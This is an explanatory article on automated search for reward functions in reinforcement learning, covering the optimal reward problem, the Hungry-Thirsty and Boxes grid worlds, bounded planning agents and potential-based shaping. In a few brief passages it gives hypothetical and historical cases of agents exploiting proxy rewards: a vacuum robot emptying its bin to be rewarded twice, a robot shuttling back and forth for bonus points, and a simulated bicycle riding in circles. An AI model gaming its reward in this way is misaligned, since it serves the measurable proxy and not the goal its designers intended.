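# Automated search for reward functions: how evolutionary and optimisation methods select proxy rewards for an outer objective

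## What it means to search for a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a number, its reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number from what the program senses or does. A person usually writes this rule. In automated reward search, a second process instead tries many reward functions, trains a program with each, and keeps the functions whose programs do best on another measure, called the outer objective. The same setup can model natural selection, with reproductive success, or fitness, as the outer objective and pleasure and pain as the rewards.

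In a robot vacuum cleaner trained by reinforcement learning, the agent is the control program. The environment is everything the program deals with, including the flat, the furniture, the dust, and the robot's own battery and sensors. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as heading for the charger when the battery runs low. The reward function might give one point for each gram of dust that a sensor in the intake registers. The hallway has no dust, so crossing it earns nothing. But it leads to the dusty kitchen, so after enough trips the program gives the hallway a high learned value, which is a prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation (a "state").

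A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, determines how much the distant kitchen counts. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that when γ is 0 only the next reward counts, and that later rewards count more as γ approaches 1. The reward function stays the same for the robot's whole life, but the values change with experience and would be different in another flat.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) counts a robot's own sensors as part of its environment, by analogy with animals. When an animal eats, its nervous system, not the food, generates the reward signal. The reward function is therefore part of how the animal is built, and evolution can alter it just as it can alter a limb.

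### Why writing the rule by hand is hard

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a flat that stays clean for months, but the robot has no sensor for that. An objective-based reward would depend only on the owner's inspection, which might come perhaps once a week, after many thousands of motor commands, and would not show which of them helped. So the designer rewards the robot for collecting dust, which it can sense and which tends to go with a clean floor. Dust collection is a proxy reward, meaning that it rewards something observable that usually accompanies the outer objective but is not identical to it. Because the two differ, a robot able to empty its bin onto the carpet could be rewarded twice for collecting the same dust.

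The same dilemma is sharper in robotics. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of current methods, describes rewards that only indicate whether the robot completed its task. These are faithful to the goal but often too sparse to learn from, while richer rewards are easier to learn from but can lead the robot away from the intended behaviour. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system in which a language model writes the reward code, cites a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Hand design is therefore already a search, though a slow one because the candidates come from one person's intuition.

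### The two loops

An automated version runs roughly as follows.

1. Propose a candidate reward function.
2. Put it into a fresh agent, draw an environment at random from the range of interest, and let the agent learn there for a whole lifetime.
3. Score the complete record of that lifetime on the outer objective.
4. Do the same in more environments and average the scores.
5. Compare the candidates, keep the better ones, and either propose new ones or stop.

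The learning in step 2 is the inner loop, and everything around it is the outer loop. Singh and colleagues followed this scheme closely. For each environment, they reset the agent's value estimates to small random numbers, simulated a lifetime and computed the fitness, then averaged the results. A good reward might score poorly merely because it was tested with unsuitable learner settings, such as how fast the learner updates its estimates and how often it acts at random. So they repeated the test over a coarse grid of settings and credited each candidate with its best average.

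In this basic scheme, the agent learns only from the candidate reward and never receives the outer score. The outer loop receives a single number per lifetime, with no information about which actions produced it. The agent's learned values are discarded when the lifetime ends, and only the reward function can carry over to the next round.

Singh and colleagues therefore expected the selected reward to capture what all the environments have in common, and the learned values to capture what is specific to one of them. The vacuum cleaner's reward can encode that dust matters, because this is true in every flat, but the cleaner has to learn the route to the kitchen anew in each one.

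The procedure requires a lot of computation because scoring each candidate reward function takes a full training run. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a modest search with five rounds of ten candidates and one million training steps per candidate takes 50 million steps. Some recent systems therefore check candidates before training and discard those whose code does not run or that rank failed attempts above successful ones.

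### The optimal reward function

The 2009 paper defines the target of the search in words. In a longer paper that followed, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

r∗ = arg max over r ∈ ℛ of 𝔼[F(h)],  with E drawn from P(E) and h drawn from ⟨A(r), E⟩

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

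- **h** is a history: the full record of what one agent observed and did over its lifetime.
- **F** is the outer objective. It turns a history into a single score, such as the number of meals eaten.
- **A** is the agent, including its learning method, its memory, its senses and all its settings. **A(r)** is that agent learning with the reward function r.
- **E** is one environment, and **P(E)** is the probability distribution that supplies it, so that common environments count for more than rare ones.
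- **⟨A(r), E⟩** is the interaction of the two. Chance enters here as well, since actions can fail and learners explore at random, and so the same agent in the same environment can produce different histories.
- **𝔼** is the expected value, the average of F(h) over all these sources of chance.
- **ℛ** is the set of candidate reward functions, which must be ones the agent can compute from its own observations and actions.
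- **arg max** picks out the candidate with the highest average. The result, **r∗**, is the optimal reward function: a rule, and not a score.

In an invented example, the robot cleans two equally common kinds of flat. A reward for picking up dust gives cleanliness scores of 80 in the first kind and 40 in the second, an average of 60. A reward for covering floor that the robot has not visited lately gives 65 in both. The search selects the floor-covering reward because its average is higher, although the dust reward does better in half of all flats. The floor-covering reward is also an intrinsic reward, meaning one given for an activity, such as exploring or playing, that serves the outer objective only indirectly.

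More than one reward function may be optimal. For some agents, doubling every reward changes no decisions, so r and 2r perform equally well. Singh and colleagues also do not require the search to find a true optimum, which usually cannot be found. They are interested in reward functions that give an agent an advantage over the same agent with other reward functions.

In a similar, more recent formulation, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* adopts from Ma and colleagues, F scores the policy that training produces. In the original, F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes. A robot that ruins three carpets while learning and then cleans perfectly does well on the newer measure but perhaps badly on the older one. The older measure favours rewards that make the agent learn quickly, and Singh and colleagues argue that lifetime fitness usually depends more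 on learning speed than on what the agent would eventually learn. That seems clearly right for an animal, but the newer measure is the natural one for a robot trained in simulation, where mistakes use up only computing time.

The objective-based reward is the one whose values over a lifetime add up to F(h). If F counts children, for instance, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. If ℛ contains the objective-based reward, the best candidate in ℛ does at least as well by definition, but the formula leaves open whether any candidate does strictly better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjecture that none does when the agent has no limits on its computation, and that the gains come from compensating for the limits of bounded agents.

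In practice, a search estimates each candidate's average from a finite number of lifetimes, so it can select a candidate that was merely lucky. Some agents also cannot sense the outer objective. For them, ℛ contains no reward based on that objective, so the search can only choose among proxies.

The other consequence is that the best reward for a clean flat depends on the agent A and the distribution of environments P(E). Changing either can change r∗ even if the outer objective stays the same. A robot that forgets which rooms it has visited may need a bonus for fresh floor, which may be useless to one that remembers. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward may perform very differently when only the learning algorithm's settings change. The environments matter too, since a bonus for brush resistance could beat other rewards in flats where thick carpet holds most of the dust, but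 not in other flats. A reward selected for one agent and one range of environments is therefore not guaranteed to work well with a different agent or range.

### Four ways of searching

Researchers have used four main families of methods to search for r∗. Exhaustive search scores every candidate on a grid of possible reward values, as Singh and colleagues did. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and improves it through variation, evaluation and selection, a cycle that Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) describe in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Gradient-based search makes small changes to the reward in the direction that would raise the outer score. Sorg, Singh and Lewis did this during a single agent's lifetime in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. In the newest family, a language model reads a description of the task, writes reward functions as code, and revises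 them based on how the trained agents performed.

The choice of search method depends partly on what the searcher already knows. A search over arbitrary programs can find rewards nobody had thought of, but it needs very many evaluations. Gradient methods need fewer, but someone must first fix the general form of the reward or make the agent's inner workings differentiable. Language models can draw on programming knowledge when proposing rewards, which replaces some of the blind variation, but researchers still have to train agents and judge the results.

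### Two neighbouring ideas

Reward search selects reward functions by how well an agent scores on the outer objective after learning from them, so a candidate can be selected even if it describes that objective badly. Reward learning instead tries to recover what people want. A program may infer which reward would explain an expert's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), or it may ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. Behaviour alone rarely identifies a single reward function, because many fit the same actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) discusses how combining several kinds of human data can remove some of this ambiguity.

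REvolve, one of the systems covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, uses human preferences to choose among candidate rewards. This is still a search, but people's judgement takes the place of the outer objective.

The other neighbour is the shaping reward, an extra payment of a special form that can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form. For a move from state s to state s′ the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

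γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, assigns a fixed number to every state. The designer may choose any Φ. To help the vacuum cleaner find its charger, let Φ be minus the distance to it in metres, and take γ as 1 for simplicity. A move from five metres away to four pays −4 − (−5) = 1. A move back costs 1. Any round trip pays nothing.

A careless bonus might instead give the robot 1 point for each metre it moves towards the dock and subtract nothing when it moves away. The robot could then collect points forever by shuttling back and forth without docking. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that do not have the potential form.

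This form is safe because the shaping rewards largely cancel when added up. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, so the shaping rewards over n steps sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ is the state after n steps. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change except rescaling the reward can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment.

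A search may restrict itself to shaping rewards, but the formula for r∗ does not require it, and Singh and colleagues argue that the restriction is too limiting. They cite a proof that adding a shaping reward amounts to starting the agent off with different value estimates, which experience then gradually overwrites. An unrestricted reward can affect the agent's behaviour throughout its life, but it can also make a different policy optimal. That risk would be unnecessary for an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method, because it could reach the best policy from a plain objective-based reward. But many agents run out of time first or cannot observe what they need to, and a guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that will never reach that policy.

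## Exhaustive search in small simulated worlds

The most direct way to find r∗ is to list many candidate rewards and test each one. This is practical only when simulating a lifetime takes little compute. Singh and colleagues therefore built two worlds of 36 squares each for their 2009 paper, and described one of them more fully in a longer 2010 paper.

### Hungry-Thirsty

The first world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a six-by-six grid. Walls with gaps divide it into four rooms of nine squares each. At the start of each lifetime, the program puts an endless supply of food in one randomly chosen corner and an endless supply of water in another, where they stay for that lifetime. The agent can step north, south, east or west, though a step sometimes fails and leaves it where it was. It can also eat, which works only on the food square, or drink, which works only on the water square.

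Two on-off flags, hunger and thirst, represent the agent's bodily state. Eating turns the hunger flag off for one step. Drinking turns the thirst flag off, and on each later step it comes back on with probability 0.1, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average. Eating fails while the agent is thirsty. Fitness, the outer objective, rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not raise it directly. An agent that stays on the food square can eat on every step until it becomes thirsty, and then gains no more fitness until it has gone to the water to drink and returned to the food.

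That trip is long compared with how long a drink prevents thirst. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reused this world and put the distance between food and water at 5 steps in the easiest layout and 16 in the hardest. Even if every step succeeds, the chance of reaching the food before thirst returns is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, in the easiest layout and 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, in the hardest.

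The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. It senses its two coordinates and the two flags, which makes 144 possible states. For each state and each of the six actions, the table holds one number, Q(s, a), an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. On most steps the agent takes the action with the highest number, and with a small probability ε it acts at random. After each step it corrects the number for the action it just took:

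Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99, initialised the table with random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001, and ran each agent for 75,000 steps without a reset.

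A candidate reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of the flags. Singh and colleagues took the numbers from a grid of values between −1 and 1 and tested 3,240 combinations. Some of these are objective-based, because they depend on hunger alone. A plain objective-based reward is positive when the agent is not hungry and exactly zero otherwise. An adjustable one may take any two values, including negative ones. The best candidate of all was neither:

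| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry for most of its life, so the top row matters most. Singh and colleagues defined the thirst penalty as the difference between the two values in that row, which for the winning reward is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. They plotted the highest fitness reached at each penalty. Every candidate that beat the best objective-based reward penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties gave any advantage.

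The penalty helps because it shortens the wait for feedback. Under an objective-based reward, drinking does not immediately change the reward. The agent has to drink by chance, reach the food in time and eat. Each update to the table then carries the value of the meal only one step back towards the water. With the penalty, drinking improves the reward almost at once, from −0.05 per step to −0.01.

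A larger reward for quenched thirst can make the agent eat too rarely. Under the winning reward, an agent that stays at the water and drinks on every step collects −0.01 forever, which at γ = 0.99 adds up to −1. Permanent thirst adds up to −5. Staying at the water is therefore far better than permanent thirst, but its return is still negative, and a routine with regular meals can do better. If the reward for being hungry and not thirsty were +0.4 instead, staying at the water would be worth 40, and a long walk to the food could easily be worth less. Singh and colleagues found candidate rewards of this kind, whose agents were free of thirst far more often than the winner's but had low fitness because they ate too rarely.

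The winning reward function gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty (1.0) as for being fed and not thirsty, which looks odd but probably has little effect on what the agent learns. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it presumably reaches the higher-reward state only when thirst happens to return just after a meal, which it cannot control.

Booth and colleagues searched 5,196 candidates in a modified version of the 2009 setup, with training divided into 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. At the same discount factor of 0.99, the best candidate was an objective-based reward that gave −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for not being hungry, regardless of thirst. The division into episodes might explain the missing thirst penalty, but so might two other differences. The agents had more than five times as many steps to learn in, which left less for a penalty to speed up, and the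 smallest penalty in the search grid was 0.05, which ruled out −0.01. The 2009 finding holds for the original setup but not for this fairly modest change to it.

Researchers still use Hungry-Thirsty as a test, including for human designers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 of them chose between rewards for it. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), most automated methods have difficulty with actions such as drinking, which earn nothing on the outer objective.

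### Boxes

The second world has the same walls and the same kind of learner, but the food is in two boxes, placed in two of the four corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat the food on that step, before the box opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent senses the condition of both boxes from anywhere in the grid, and its fitness is the number of times it eats.

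The candidate rewards again ignore location and assign a value to each of the seven possible combinations of hunger and box condition. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 such rewards under two conditions. In the constant condition, closed boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so the agent cannot gain fitness in the first half of its life. They meant the step condition as an extreme model of childhood, in which an animal plays before its behaviour has consequences.

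The 2010 paper lists the winners beside the best objective-based rewards:

| Situation | Constant: winner | Constant: best objective-based | Step: winner | Step: best objective-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
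| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, opening a box raises a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 for one step, whether or not there is food inside. The agent can therefore learn where the boxes are and how to reach and open them during the first half of its life, when there is no food. When food appears at step 10,000, it starts eating at close to its full rate. Under the best objective-based reward, every step of the first half gives −0.01 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to open boxes. Once food appears, it eats rarely at first, then more often as it learns that opening boxes leads to food.

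The winning reward also changes how the agent eats. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and walking between the boxes usually takes fewer, so an agent does better by running back and forth than by waiting. Agents with the winning reward learned to do this, while agents with the best objective-based reward mostly stayed near one box until it closed. The winning reward is higher for a meal eaten while both boxes are open, which probably encourages running back and forth. As with water, this incentive can be too strong. Some candidate rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

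In the table, the reward for opening boxes is smaller in the step condition, where agents have the most to gain from practice, than in the constant condition. The step winner gives only 0.04 more for a half-open box than its usual hungry value, while the constant winner gives 0.1 or 0.2. The size of a selected reward is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour matters for fitness.

The step condition also shows why Singh and colleagues did not limit the search to shaping rewards, whose effect fades with experience. A shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

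### What the reward holds and what learning finds

In every Hungry-Thirsty world, food and water exist, thirst returns at a certain rate, and a thirsty agent cannot eat, but the corners that hold the food and water differ from one world to the next. Singh and colleagues read both experiments as confirming their prediction that the reward would capture the facts common to all worlds and learning would capture those that vary. The winning reward penalises thirst in every world, and the learned table holds a route between two particular corners. They inspected one agent's policy and found mostly correct choices throughout the two rooms that held the food and water, and mostly random choices in the other two rooms, where the agent hardly ever went.

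The design guaranteed part of this result, because the candidate rewards had no access to the agent's location and so could not have stored a route. But the search was free to ignore thirst and the boxes, so its use of them is a real finding. The reasoning behind the division also seems sound for a search that could reward location. With food equally likely in any corner, a bonus for standing in the north-east corner would help in some lifetimes and hurt in others. If the food were always in the north-east, such a search might well select that bonus, and the agent would have less to learn.

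This result partly conflicts with the advice in a standard textbook, which Barto co-wrote, that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. A penalty for thirst partly specifies how to achieve the goal. Singh and colleagues still think this is good advice for people who write rewards by intuition, because agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal and never reach the goal. But they claim that rewards containing useful guidance exist, and that finding them takes an extensive search.

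### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Psychologists call behaviour extrinsically motivated when an animal does it for a specific outcome, and intrinsically motivated when the animal does it for its own sake. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harry Harlow's 1950 work on monkeys that spent hours solving mechanical puzzles for no reward. In Clark Hull's theory, which was dominant at the time, all motivation came from biological needs such as hunger. On that view, animals could only become curious by learning that exploring led to food or comfort.

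The evidence contradicted this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection. A learned reward also loses its force unless it is regularly re-paired with the thing it predicts, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without this. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the reward for exploring, as it did the reward for eating.

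Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, both of which are built in, differ only in degree. In their account, activities of either kind are rewarding because they tended to lead to reproductive success, some more directly than others. Sex is closer to reproduction than childhood play is, but both only predict it. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, a short restatement by Barto, Singh and Lewis, describes a continuum that depends on how direct and how complex the relationship to reproductive success is.

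In its two experiments, the 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Neither counts towards fitness, and in the step condition the two differences in reward are the same, from −0.05 to −0.01. The labels come from the names of the states, since nothing in the reward function marks one as a bodily need and the other as play.

This is a good argument against a sharp boundary in the reward signal itself. It is weaker as a theory of motivation, because nobody has supplied a measure of how directly an activity contributes to fitness, and one cannot be derived from the simulations. In them, fitness is defined as meals eaten, so eating contributes to it as directly as any activity can, but in an animal eating is several steps away from having offspring.

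### Why the winners contain negative rewards

In Boxes, the best objective-based rewards give a slightly negative value to every hungry step. The best of those that give hungry steps zero did far worse. In theory this difference should not matter, because adding a constant c to every reward in an endless life adds c/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. A reward of 0.5 for a meal and −0.01 otherwise therefore favours the same policies as a reward of 0.51 for a meal and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues use this fact to justify searching only rewards between −1 and 1.

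The difference comes from the table's starting estimates. If a hungry step gives a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for an action falls from about 0 to about −0.005 the first time the agent tries it in some state. The untried actions in that state still have estimates between −0.001 and 0.001, so they look better, and the agent chooses one of them on its next visit. In this way it works through its options without random moves. The starting estimates are called optimistic because they are higher than what the agent will receive. With a plain reward, estimates stay near zero until the first meal, so untried actions have no such advantage and the agent depends much more on chance to find food.

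Singh and colleagues qualified this explanation with "presumably", but other work supports it. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either penalising every action or changing the starting values makes Q-learning tractable. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, extended the equivalence to learners that use a neural network instead of a table. In one test, an agent had to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one and received a reward of 1 only at the goal. Subtracting a constant from every reward made the agent learn much faster, and it outperformed a method that explicitly rewards rarely tried actions. Adding a constant instead makes a learner keep to familiar actions. *On the Importance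 of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies the negative shift to an agent that explored too little while learning to tune another algorithm.

Part of what the search selected is a correction for a table that starts near zero. Comparing the three types of reward roughly separates this effect from what the rewards reflect about the world. Plain and adjustable objective-based rewards differ only by a constant and a scale, so any gain from one to the other comes from the learner, not from information about food. The winning rewards also beat the best adjustable ones, which could already use negative values, so better exploration from optimism cannot fully explain the thirst penalty or the reward for opening boxes. These reflect something about the world, though their exact sizes may still depend on the learner, since the search varied the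 learning rate and the amount of random action but kept the starting table and the discount factor fixed.

Results with other learners support this reading. In the 2010 paper's foraging experiment, where the agent plans ahead from a model, every objective-based reward produces exactly the same behaviour, so negative values no longer have an advantage. Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards hardly carries over from one learner to another. They also tried two methods that adjust the policy directly instead of picking the action with the highest estimated value. For both, the best of 107 candidate rewards was 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. The −0.05 in the first table therefore reflects how Q-learning works, not how bad it is to be hungry and thirsty.

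### What exhaustive search can and cannot establish

The two searches show that a proxy reward can beat every objective-based reward on the same grid, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵ in the 2009 comparisons). They provide little evidence of how often this happens, because Singh and colleagues designed the worlds to make indirect behaviour worthwhile. For instance, they chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between the boxes would beat waiting at one.

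The researchers also chose what the rewards could depend on. They limited the search to hunger, thirst and the condition of the boxes, which are the features that matter in these worlds, and this left much less to search for. For Boxes, they picked the grid of values after experimenting with various rewards in that world, so some human trial and error came before the automated search.

The grids were coarse as well. The search in Boxes tested 54,000 candidates, fewer than the 78,125 needed to try five values for each of the seven situations. The winners are the best points on their grids, so a penalty of 0.03 or 0.045 might have done better than 0.04.

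A finer grid or a larger world quickly makes exhaustive search impractical. If each of the 54,000 candidates had 200 lifetimes of 20,000 steps, the step condition alone would take 216 billion simulated steps for every setting of the learner. With five values per situation, each further situation that the reward can distinguish multiplies the number of candidates by five. Singh and colleagues accepted this much computation because they wanted to see which rewards would perform best, and left efficiency to others. Niekum and colleagues soon replaced exhaustive search with genetic programming, which evolves reward functions as small programs.

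## Planning agents with limits

In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, the winning rewards helped agents that had limited time to learn. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues offered a more general explanation. A reward that differs from the designer's goal can help because the agent has limits, and which reward helps depends on what those limits are. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead needs a different reward from an agent whose model of the world is wrong.

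In his dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) points out that an agent with limits will usually be poor at maximising any reward, including a substitute for the designer's. The particular agent must therefore be able to pursue the substitute well, and doing so must serve the designer's goal.

### Six agents

The 2010 paper defines six agents, which differ in their reward and in how freely the designer can choose their other settings, such as planning depth or learning rate. Three receive the objective-based reward. The first, called the conventional agent, uses the designer's usual settings, the second uses the best settings that the available computer can run, and the third uses the best settings with no limit on computing. The other three allow the same choices of settings, but use a reward found by search.

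By definition, searching over rewards cannot make the best available agent worse. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the search often makes the agent strictly better when computing is limited, and that it adds nothing when computing is unlimited, because an agent that already maximises the objective-based reward perfectly has no errors to correct. (They name the wrong pair of agents here, apparently by mistake, but Sorg names the right pair in his dissertation.) The conjecture about limited agents needs evidence, while the one about unlimited agents is nearly true by definition, since an unlimited designer may pick any rule for choosing actions, including the best one.

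Finding the best settings for a computer with limited resources is usually intractable, so the experiments compare a conventional agent with the same agent using a reward found by search. They don't show whether better settings would have helped as much.

### A worm that moves

The main test is a foraging world of three rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows into dead-end corridors that open only onto the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at random at the end of one of the other two. The agent senses its own position, the worm's position and whether it is hungry. The outer objective is the long-run average number of worms it eats per step, so a reward that only speeds up early learning does not score higher.

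Unlike the Q-learners in Hungry-Thirsty, this agent builds a model of its world. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and uses these shares as probabilities, T. Before every move it looks d steps ahead and computes the value of each action:

Q(s, a, d) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, b, d − 1)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions b. All values at depth 0 are zero. The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

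The longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, takes six moves. Eating takes another step and the reward follows one step later, so a plan has to be eight steps deep to include the next meal from every position. With a shallower plan and the objective-based reward, the agent often assigns every action a value of zero and wanders at random until it comes within range of the worm.

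The search chose among rewards of the form

R(s, a) = w₁ · fed(s) + w₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where fed(s) is 1 on the step after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took action a in state s. If the agent took the action one step ago, the bracket is 0. After two steps it is 0.5 and after ten it is 0.9. A positive w₂ therefore pays the agent for doing what it has not done recently, which sends it through the corridors systematically when no worm is within range. Weights of 1 and 0 give the objective-based reward. Doubling both weights changes no decision, so the search only considered pairs whose squares add up to 1.

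Sorg and colleagues ran a separate search for each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested the best reward from each over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The searched reward brought no gain at depth 0, because an agent that does not plan acts at random under any reward. It also brought no gain at depth 8 or more, where the objective-based reward already produced optimal behaviour. The gains were large at the depths in between, and in some cases an agent with the searched reward did at least as well as one that used the objective-based reward and planned two steps deeper.

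By design, the reward cannot help at the shallowest or deepest planning depths, so the finding is how much it helps at the depths in between. The experiment still supports the boundedness explanation more directly than Hungry-Thirsty or Boxes does, because it changes only the agent's planning depth and keeps the world and the candidate rewards the same.

### When the worm is hidden

In another version, the agent can plan any distance ahead but senses the worm only when standing on the same square. Its model treats its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it has no record of which corridors it has just checked. The search again chose the weights for eating and recency.

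| Agent | Weight for eating | Weight for recency | Worms per step | Steps per worm, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Objective-based reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm can be | – | – | 0.1153 | 9 |

The objective-based agent ate only one or two worms in 200,000 steps, about 700 times fewer than an agent acting at random. Sorg reports that it tends to get stuck exploring the same location. The way it builds its model probably explains why. If it has found one worm, at the end of the top corridor, its counts give some chance of finding a worm whenever it steps onto that square. The next worm is actually in another corridor and will stay there until the agent eats it, but the model cannot represent this, so it treats each return to the top corridor as a new, independent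 chance of finding a worm. Every empty visit lowers the estimated chance, to 10% after one find in ten visits and 0.1% after one in a thousand, but never to zero. If the agent has found no worms elsewhere, its model gives it no reason to go there.

The winning weights make these returns unattractive. If the agent steps off the square and straight back on, it repeats an action from two steps earlier, which earns 0.989 × 0.5, or about 0.49. An action it has not taken for 20 steps earns about 0.94. The difference of 0.45 is three times the reward for a meal, so the agent would not stay at the same square even if it were wrongly certain of finding food there. The recency weight has to be large because, according to Sorg, it must overcome a model that wrongly predicts food nearby, as well as encourage exploration.

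The agent still eats, although the weight for eating is small. When it finds a worm, it has usually not eaten there recently, so eating probably also earns most of the recency reward.

The recency reward also gives the agent a form of memory. Computing c requires storing when the agent last took each action in each state, which is information the model lacks. Part of the improvement therefore comes from this extra information, which reaches the agent through its reward.

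### Other limits, other rewards

Two more experiments use agents whose models are wrong in only part of the world. In the Dark Room, a shortcut between two possible worm locations runs through two dark squares that the agent's location sensor cannot tell apart. Under the objective-based reward, the agent repeatedly enters the room and leaves on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. In the Windy world, a fan on the shortcut blows the agent away from the worm, but the model assumes that the worm's position does not affect the agent's movement.

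Here the candidate rewards combined eating, recent errors in the model's predictions, and a bonus for rarely tried actions that fades with experience. The search gave prediction errors a large negative weight, which made the agent take the longer but more predictable route:

| Reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-based | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
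| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best possible on the longer route | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world, and so did a version with rounded weights. A reward that corrects a weakness of the agent may therefore work in any environment that exposes the same weakness. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary, and they built both worlds themselves. The table also doesn't show that the reward removes the limit entirely. In the Dark Room, an agent that kept track of its position would probably take the shortcut and eat more.

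### Why shaping rewards are not enough

A shaping reward built from a potential Φ leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the failure that motivated this form. In a 1998 experiment, a program steering a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. Reward search instead guards against such failures through the outer objective, on which a candidate reward that makes the agent circle scores badly.

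The agent looking for a hidden worm plans without a depth limit in a faulty model. The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies even to a faulty model, so shaping with a potential that depends only on what the agent currently senses cannot change which actions are best according to the model. With such shaping, the agent would still keep returning to the same empty square. The recency reward helps because it does change which actions are best.

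Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different squares it has visited. Like Sorg and colleagues, they explain added rewards as corrections, here for learners that misjudge the value of information or of their current position. But for ordinary reinforcement learning, their proof that the added reward cannot make the final policy worse assumes that the potential is bounded and never decreases. Such a potential must level off, and the incentive to explore then disappears, whereas in the foraging world the agent has to keep exploring for as long as worms keep moving.

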